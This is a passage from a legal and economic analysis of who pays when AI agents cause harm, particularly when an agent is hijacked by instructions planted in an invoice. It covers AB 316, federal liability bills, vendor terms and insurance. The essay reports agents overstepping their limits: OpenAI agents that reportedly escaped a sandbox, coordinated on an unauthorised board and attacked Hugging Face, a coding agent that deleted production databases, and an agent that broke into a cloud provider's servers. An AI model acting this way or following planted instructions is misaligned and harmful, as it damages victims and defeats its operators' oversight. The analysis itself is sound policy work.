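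That clause may let companies make much of the forbidden argument in other words. According to the California Assembly analysis, the bill was meant to stop companies from arguing that their AI had acted unforeseeably, but the enacted text allows evidence about foreseeability. In IMDA's example of the agent that broke into a cloud provider's servers to book a class, the company could probably argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, although it could not call the agent an independent cause.

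The Senate committee knew of no defendant that had won with the autonomy argument. The only attempt it cited was Air Canada's, which failed. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. A bookkeeping firm that took reasonable care still owes nothing in negligence, so in the economic example the firm would still remove the agent's payment cap.

### Can the firm still blame an attacker?

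AB 316 doesn't mention attackers, but its wording lets the firm argue that an attacker hijacked its agent. If the firm says a criminal planted an instruction in an invoice, it is blaming a person, not claiming that the AI acted autonomously. The firm could use the planted instruction as evidence about causation, foreseeability or another person's fault.

The firm could not argue that it is not responsible because the agent itself chose to follow the planted line. At trial, that argument would be hard to separate from one about what the attacker did, because the firm's expert would have to explain why the agent followed the text in the invoice instead of the bookkeeper's instructions. A judge would probably admit that explanation as evidence of the attacker's actions, but not let the firm present the model's choice as a separate excuse.

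A defendant may argue that an attacker was responsible, but the argument may fail. The Pennsylvania court in *Dittman* held that a theft the defendant should have expected does not break the causal link. A California court that reasoned the same way would not excuse a firm that had ignored public warnings about planted instructions.

Comparative fault may help the firm more. A jury could assign percentages of fault to the firm, the developer and the attacker. Under a separate California rule, a defendant at fault owes the victim's entire economic loss but only its share of non-economic losses, such as distress. Suppose the leak costs employees $500,000 in fraud and the court values their distress at $200,000. If the jury finds the firm 25% at fault, the firm owes all of the $500,000 but only $50,000 for distress. It could try to recover part of the $500,000 from the developer.

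AB 316 therefore treats two equally careless firms differently if only one of them can find a line of text planted by an attacker. It bars both from blaming the AI, but the firm that finds the line can shift part of the loss to the attacker. As under *Rickards v Lothian*, this gives a firm a reason to look for suspicious text after an accident.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Much of the debate in Congress in autumn 2026 concerned an incident in which nobody had hijacked the agents. OpenAI's agents had escaped from an internal security test and broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed their role on 21 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that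 about 700 of them carried out the attack.

Malwarebytes' *OpenAI's agent escaped its sandbox during a security test* (2026) reports that both companies investigated and ruled out a deliberate attack by a person. OpenAI both developed and deployed the agent, so the incident did not raise the question of how to divide a loss between a developer and a separate deployer.

On 29 September LASST, a public interest law nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California state court, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). *Open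 AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reported a lawsuit over the incident on 16 November. The litigation is at an early stage, and a final judgment could be years away.

AB 316 prevents OpenAI from defending itself by saying that its agents acted autonomously, and OpenAI has no attacker to blame. It can still argue that it took reasonable care or that the break-in was unforeseeable. The litigation could therefore show how much AB 316 achieves, but it is unlikely to settle whether deployers are liable when they can blame a criminal.

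### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration has said it would rather rely on liability than on new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). President Trump has said that the Justice Department should also intervene if models get out of hand.

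This policy depends on victims being able to win in court. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, objected that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, adds that the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. A company whose agent unexpectedly breaks into a server may not have intended it to do so.

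The hacking law is easier to apply when a company wants its agent to enter a system. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent for entering password-protected areas through customers' accounts. A federal district court thought the marketplace was likely to win and ordered the developer to stop, but that order is on hold during an appeal. The developer had built its agent to visit the site, whereas the bookkeeping firm never wanted its agent to send anyone the payroll records.

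Weil's gap is narrower in a hijacking, because the attacker has committed a crime and is liable for it. But the employees may be no better off if the firm was careful and they cannot find the attacker. Bessent's term "creators" also leaves unclear what a business owes if it uses a model someone else created. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

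### Four proposals

Three federal proposals and one model bill for the states would answer parts of that question.

| Proposal | Who pays | For what harm | Standard | Defences and limits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Physical, property, financial, reputational and psychological harm | Negligence, or strict liability for a defective product | The deployer can leave the case if the developer can pay | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; not law |
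| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Damage and loss from hacking | Fault, with a stricter test for developers | Operators lacked the required knowledge; developers had reasonable safeguards | Announced in October 2026; not law |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm caused by AI agents | Strict liability | Reasonable care is no defence | Draft released in October 2026 |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophes only | Strict liability | Autonomy is no defence; deployers are exempt | Model text published in July 2026 |

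The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and supporters would have to introduce it again.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so unlike the EU's product liability directive, it would cover the losses that hijackings usually cause.

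The bookkeeping client's employees could sue the developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect. For a defect, the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". But to win a claim based on defective design, the employees would generally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. They might propose an agent that asks for approval before sending payroll records to a new address. If no such alternative existed, they would have to show that the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

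They would also need to show that the defect was a proximate cause of their loss. The bill does not list a criminal's act as a defence, but the developer could argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause. The bill would help the employees by allowing a court to infer a defect from the incident itself if such incidents ordinarily result from defects and this one did not result solely from other causes. The developer would reply that well-designed agents sometimes follow planted text too.

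The firm would be liable as a developer if it had substantially modified the agent or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. Neither provision covers a firm that carelessly left payroll access on during invoice work, if the developer intended the agent to have such access. If the developer is in the case and can pay, the court must dismiss such a firm at the firm's request. Employees could still sue the firm for negligence under state law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* explains that the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

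If the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, however, the firm may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed, even if the firm was careful and could not have discovered the defect. The firm could claim the money back from the developer, but it will recover little if the developer is insolvent.

The firm's client might get nothing under the bill. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals may sue. A client that is a company would probably have to rely on its contract and state law to recover the stolen payment.

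**The AI Agent Accountability Act.** Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced this bill around the time of a Senate hearing on rogue agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to the fullest account, a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking, and developers if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

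Both standards depend on fault, and the one for operators is harder to meet. The bookkeeping firm did not know that its agent would send out the payroll records, so it would probably escape liability even if it had been careless. The firm could also argue that the agent had not hacked anything, because the agent had been given access to the records. The bill would fit better if a planted line had made the agent break into a supplier's computers, especially if someone had already warned the firm about that weakness, as a researcher warned Cline.

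The hearing covered agents that attack on their own and criminals who use AI as a tool. For example, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described an AI model that guided an attacker into a water facility's control network. A hijacking is a third situation, in which the operator is also a victim of the attacker. It makes sense not to treat that operator as a criminal, but that does not settle whether the operator should compensate the people its agent harmed.

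Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the **CLAIM Act** in October 2026. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The employees count as third parties because they have no contract with the developer.

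Of the four proposals, this one might do the most for hijacking victims when everyone has been careful, depending on how the final text deals with attackers and financial loss. If it let an attacker's crime excuse the developer, as in *Rickards*, it would change little for victims. If it followed the Alaskan explosives case, the developer would have to pay for most hijackings. The bookkeeping firm would remain subject to negligence law unless the final text also dealt with deployers.

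The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) as a model bill for state legislatures. It has no legal force until a legislature adopts it. The bill would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that includes blasting. It covers general-purpose models able to cause a catastrophe, made by developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. Legislatures may choose a different threshold.

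A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months. A single $2 million hijacking of the bookkeeping firm would be far below the $1 billion threshold. More than 500 such losses in a year might exceed it, for example if one attack worked against every firm using the same agent. But a court would also have to treat stolen money as property damage.

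Like AB 316, the model bill rules out the defence that the AI acted autonomously. Unlike AB 316, it also imposes strict liability as a separate rule. But it leaves open whether an attacker's crime excuses the developer. It makes developers liable for "all catastrophic harm" their models cause, which favours victims, but it also refers to the common law of dangerous activities, which might lead a court to the disputed cases on sabotage.

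### Developers first

Where these proposals impose strict liability, they impose it first on developers, as does the EU's directive. Legislators therefore largely favor strict liability for developers and fault-based liability for deployers. The AI LEAD Act is a partial exception, because it could make a careful deployer pay for an absent developer's defective product. Barnes & Thornburg explain that a draft Senate bill from March 2026 would also create new liability for both groups, including strict liability for developers. The Hawley–Murphy bill imposes no strict liability.

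The main argument for starting with developers is that they control the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that developers alone decide how to design, train and test a model, while smaller companies that use it can do little to test or fix it. EchoLeak supports this, since Microsoft's customers could not repair the flaw in Copilot. The institute also objects to developers using contracts to shift liability onto their customers.

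The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) also argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. Under strict liability, they would not have to. A developer is also more likely than a small deployer to be able to pay for a catastrophe. The AI LEAD Act's findings include a related concern that unpredictable liability threatens small businesses in particular.

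Some critics oppose putting this burden on developers at all. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's calls for new AI regulation also put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House. Ramakrishnan's worry that strictly liable developers may withhold useful features also applies.

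Another objection is that developers do not control every factor in a hijacking. The bookkeeping firm chose to let its agent open payroll records and make large payments, and Copilot's customers chose which files the assistant could access. If only the developer pays for the harm that remains after everyone has taken care, the deployer has little reason to make those choices cautiously.

If developers were strictly liable for the harm from hijacked agents and deployers were liable only for carelessness, developers could use their prices to give deployers a reason to limit an agent's authority. In the economic example, wide authority is worth $90,000 a year to the deploying firm and requires $80,000 of defences. It leaves $40,000 of expected harm, compared with $20,000 for a capped agent.

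| How the developer recovers its expected costs | Extra yearly cost of wide authority to the firm | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| The same surcharge for every customer | $80,000 | Removes the cap |
| $20,000 more for wide authority | $100,000 | Keeps the cap |

With the second price, strict liability for developers leads the firm to the same choice as strict liability for deployers. But the developer needs to know what each agent can do and how much harm it could cause. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer can see its permissions, though it may not know how much money passes through the firm's accounts.

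A company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot charge for each use or turn off a dangerous permission. The institute's model bill would still make the company strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. That could give it a strong reason to test the model before publishing it, or not to publish it. But the bill would give a bookkeeper who downloads the model no reason to be more careful about which accounts to connect. That reason would still have to come from contracts, negligence law or an insurer.

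## Contracts, insurance and insolvency: who pays in the end

If a court orders the bookkeeping firm to compensate its client's employees, the firm will try to recover the money from the agent's developer or from an insurer. If it recovers little, it may be unable to pay. Firms can foresee much of this when they decide how much to spend on defences, so the same liability rule can affect firms differently.

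### Twelve months' fees

Suppose the firm built its agent on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and accepted the standard business terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for what their agents do and for any payments the agents make. Customers must also set "appropriate limits" and review the agents' actions. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should review the model's output. Neither document mentions prompt injection.

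Both companies offer indemnities, which are promises to cover outsiders' claims against the customer, but only for intellectual property claims, such as a complaint that the model's output infringes copyright. Google Cloud describes its indemnities for generative AI in the same way. The table compares Anthropic's terms, including its *Service Specific Terms*, with OpenAI's, including a May 2025 version of its business agreement.

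| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outside claims the customer covers for the developer | Those related to data the customer supplied or to prohibited uses | Those related to the customer's applications, its content or a breach of the agreement |
| Most the developer pays for other losses | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully |
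| Preview features | No indemnity, and at most $1,000 | No indemnity and no liability |

If the firm pays $12,000 a year in fees and a hijacking costs it $2 million, it can normally recover at most $12,000. Anthropic's limit expressly covers negligence and strict product liability, although both companies' limits apply only as far as the law allows.

The limit also weakens the developer's incentive to improve its defences. In the economic example, a filter halves a 10% yearly chance of a $2 million loss. A developer that owed the whole loss would save an average of $100,000 a year by building the filter, but one that owed at most $12,000 would save only $600. Making the deployer strictly liable and letting it recover from a careless developer would therefore achieve little unless the law overrode such terms.

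The firm may even have to pay the developer. Suppose the employees sue Anthropic because its model followed the planted line. Anthropic could argue that the firm must cover the claim because it relates to the invoice, which the firm supplied. The firm would reply that its indemnity excludes claims arising from Anthropic's own violations of law, and a court or arbitrator would have to decide whether negligence counts as such a violation. The 12-month limit does not apply to these indemnities, so the firm could owe far more than it paid in fees.

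The contract terms do not bind the employees, who never agreed to them. They can still sue the developer for their full loss if the law gives them a claim. The contract only determines whether the developer can then pass the cost to the firm.

The firm might get better terms from a company that sells finished bookkeeping agents. Loyal Agents, a research site that archives AI companies' terms, points out that such a company can accept limited duties to its customers even if the model's developer does not. The seller, instead of the bookkeeper, would then bear the losses those duties cover without being able to recover them from the developer. But the bookkeeper could recover only as much as the seller could afford to pay.

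### Which policy covers a hijacking?

General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage that a business causes. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for US policies, introduced three exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to adopt. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

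- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some invasions of privacy.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that deals with products and completed work.

In July an executive at ISO's parent company, who had helped write the exclusions, did not know how many insurers were using them. The exclusions matter most to businesses whose agents could injure people or damage property, because general liability policies rarely cover stolen money. The bookkeeping firm might have tried to claim for the payroll leak as an invasion of privacy, but CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would make that much harder.

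Its professional liability policy, which insures against mistakes in its work for clients, is more likely to cover the client's stolen payment. But some insurers are withdrawing here too. The insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" exclusion for professional and management policies that applies to any use of AI and any failure in the policyholder's AI procedures. A firm with that exclusion would probably have no professional cover for a hijacking, even if it lost the case because of its own careless supervision.

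Cyber insurance has moved the other way. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading cyber insurers now state that a security failure still counts as one when AI causes it. But the limits on this cover can be low. A firm with $5 million of cyber insurance might have only $500,000 for an AI claim.

Insurers also usually write cyber policies on the assumption that an intruder got in. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's production databases using a valid credential with too many permissions. Nobody had attacked the company, so its cyber policy might not have covered the loss. The bookkeeping firm is in a better position because it can point to an attacker, but its insurer could object that the attacker never logged in and that the firm itself had let the agent open the payroll records.

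Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, call this a grey area because the claim may depend on whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They expect most injection claims to remain under cyber policies and specialised AI policies to add cover for errors by the model or agent.

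Several insurers now sell such policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million of cover for harm from AI agents, Armilla offers up to $25 million for AI liability, and the insurer HSB launched a policy for small businesses in March 2026. Leung and colleagues found public positions on 461 combinations of threat and product, of which 52.7% were claims to provide cover. They treat that share as an upper limit because they worked mainly from marketing material rather than signed policies.

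One attack might also work against every firm using the same model. An insurer can cover one bookkeeper's $2 million loss because most other policyholders will have no claim that year, but if thousands of agents have the same weakness, many policyholders could claim at once. Infosecurity Magazine reports that some insurers already exclude events where a single AI failure harms many customers. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers this combined risk across insurers.

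### Do safer agents get cheaper insurance?

Some insurers ask about the precautions a court would also consider. AIUC ties its cover to a technical standard and to independent audits, in which testers try to make agents leak data or act dangerously. It told Fortune in 2025 that its prices would reflect how safe each system was. According to Adversa AI, the insurer QBE expects access controls, monitoring, audit trails and injection defences to be in place already. Adversa also says that insurers want to see test results, but it sells security testing and so has a commercial interest in that claim.

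There is little evidence that premiums depend on these precautions. Leung and colleagues conclude that insurers do not appear to price an agent's configuration directly in current products. They think underwriters should check, before offering cover, whether an agent can access private data, reads untrusted material and can communicate with outsiders, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The bookkeeping agent has all three features.

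An insurer would need to know a lot about the agent to do that. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, from Insurance Thought Leadership, explains that insurers can scan a company's network for weak security from outside, but cannot see what an agent is allowed to do or which of its actions need approval. Policyholders are reluctant to share these details in case the insurer later uses them to refuse a claim. Li, an actuary, adds in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents leave thin records and do not always behave the same way twice. Insurers also have few past claims to learn from. When Leung and colleagues wrote, AIUC and Armilla had been selling this cover for less than two years, and no insurer had published its losses.

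Whether premiums reflect precautions matters as much as the choice of liability rule. Suppose a strictly liable firm buys full cover for an agent with wide authority, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected loss. The premium is $200,000 a year with no added defences and $40,000 with a filter and monitoring. Those defences cost $80,000, which is less than the $160,000 they take off the premium, so the firm buys them, as it would without insurance.

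If the insurer cannot tell which firms have defences and charges everyone $100,000, defences no longer reduce a firm's bill. Many firms would buy none, and the insurer would then lose $100,000 a year on each of them. It could raise the premium to $200,000 or stop selling the cover. It could also make the filter and monitoring a condition of the policy, but then it might refuse to pay if the firm had let the monitoring lapse. The employees would then have to collect from the firm itself, with no insurance to cover the claim.

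### A firm with $500,000 to lose

The economic example assumed that the firm could pay for a $2 million hijacking. Suppose it has no insurance and only $500,000 to lose. If it is strictly liable and gives its agent wide authority, its choices look like this:

| Added defences | Cost of defences | Expected payments | Firm's total | Expected harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
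| Filter | $30,000 | $25,000 | $55,000 | $75,000 |
| Filter and monitoring | $80,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |

The firm buys no defences. A solvent firm would buy both, because it would have to pay for the other $1.5 million as well.

Under negligence, the same firm would meet a standard that cost $30,000, since ignoring it would cost $50,000 in expected payments, but it would not meet one that cost $80,000. A court that required only the filter would therefore protect people from this firm better than a court that required both precautions.

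Victims would even be better off under the lower standard than under strict liability. They would receive nothing from a firm that had the filter, and would bear $100,000 of expected harm a year. Under strict liability they would have a claim after every hijacking, but the firm would have no security defences and could pay only a quarter of each loss, so they would bear $150,000 a year.

Negligence also leads a wider range of firms to take both precautions. Under strict liability, a firm buys the filter only if it has more than $600,000 at stake, and adds monitoring only if it has about $1.67 million at stake. If negligence law requires both precautions, a firm with slightly more than $1 million at stake will buy both, because doing so removes all of its liability rather than only part of the risk.

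Limited assets also remove strict liability's main advantage in the original example, which was that it led the firm to keep the agent's payment cap. The firm can pay in full for the $200,000 loss a capped agent might cause, but not for the larger loss an agent with wide authority might cause, so it expects to pay $20,000 a year for the first and $50,000 for the second. It will remove the cap if wide authority is worth more than $30,000 a year. If wide authority is worth $90,000, the firm gains $60,000 a year by removing the cap, but society has a net loss of $90,000, because expected harm rises from $20,000 to $200,000.

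The employees may receive less than the firm loses. If the firm becomes insolvent, a bank with security over its assets is normally paid before people with ordinary damages claims. A liability policy is more useful to them because English law lets victims claim directly from an insolvent firm's insurer, though the insurer can still rely on the policy's exclusions.

### Insurance, capital or the developer's money

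A firm with $500,000 to lose has little reason to insure itself fully. Even at a fair price, defending and insuring an agent with wide authority would cost the firm $120,000 a year, compared with $50,000 if it did neither.

A legislature could make insurance compulsory for agents that can cause large losses. If premiums reflected the risk, the firm would face the full cost of wide authority and would keep the cap, since a capped agent would need only about $20,000 of insurance a year. If premiums did not reflect the risk, victims would get paid but the firm would have little reason to prevent hijackings. If insurers refused to offer cover, the law would in practice ban wide authority for every firm that needed a policy. The recent exclusions make that a real possibility, so the legislature would first have to check that firms could buy suitable cover.

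Requiring firms to hold enough assets puts their own money at risk, so it doesn't depend on insurers knowing what an agent can do. But it would be expensive for small firms. Suppose a firm had to set aside another $1.5 million to use wide authority, at a cost of 5% a year, or $75,000. This would raise the cost of wide authority under strict liability from $100,000 to $175,000. A firm that gained $150,000 from wide authority would give it up, even though society would benefit from its use.

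Victims could instead claim from the developer whatever the firm cannot pay. A large developer can afford more claims, but could recover almost nothing from an insolvent bookkeeper under an indemnity. It would therefore have a reason to cap the payments its agents can make by default, or to sell agents with wide authority only to insured customers. The AI LEAD Act does the reverse, making the deployer liable in place of a developer that cannot pay. However, a careful developer would have to pay for harm caused by a customer's reckless permissions, and might refuse to supply small firms as a result.

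*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses no-fault funds that would compensate people harmed by AI agents without deciding who was to blame. Such a fund could pay the employees even if the firm had closed. Like an insurer, though, it would need to charge firms more for agents with wide authority and weak defences, or careful firms would subsidise careless ones.

### A company run by its agent

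*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, which would let a court trace the action to the company and its owners.

Arbel and colleagues want the law to influence AI systems directly as well as through their owners. An A-corp's AI managers would need its money and computing power to pursue their goals, so the prospect of paying damages would give them a reason to take precautions and supervise other agents carefully.

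This would help victims of a hijacking who did not know whose agent had harmed them. It seems less suited to deterring harm from prompt injection, because an agent that treats an attacker's instruction as genuine does not predict the loss it is about to cause. A hijacked manager might also spend the A-corp's assets with a valid certificate, leaving less for the victims. The manager could reduce this danger by giving only narrow permissions to the agents that read outside material.

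The obvious objection is that an A-corp could shield its owners from liability. The bookkeeping firm might put its agent in an A-corp with $20,000 in the bank, withdraw the profits regularly and let the A-corp go bankrupt after a hijacking. If the firm could lose only that $20,000, even a 10% yearly chance of a hijacking would cost it $2,000 a year on average, so almost no defence would be worth buying. A firm could try this today with an ordinary subsidiary, although it might remain liable for its own negligence if it still controlled the agent.

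Arbel and colleagues would allow owners to be held responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The employees could then again sue the bookkeeping firm for negligence, but they would again have to prove what a careful owner would have done. If the firm had been careful, the employees could collect only what was left in the A-corp. A legislature could reduce that risk by issuing certificates only to A-corps with enough insurance or capital for the authority their agents have.
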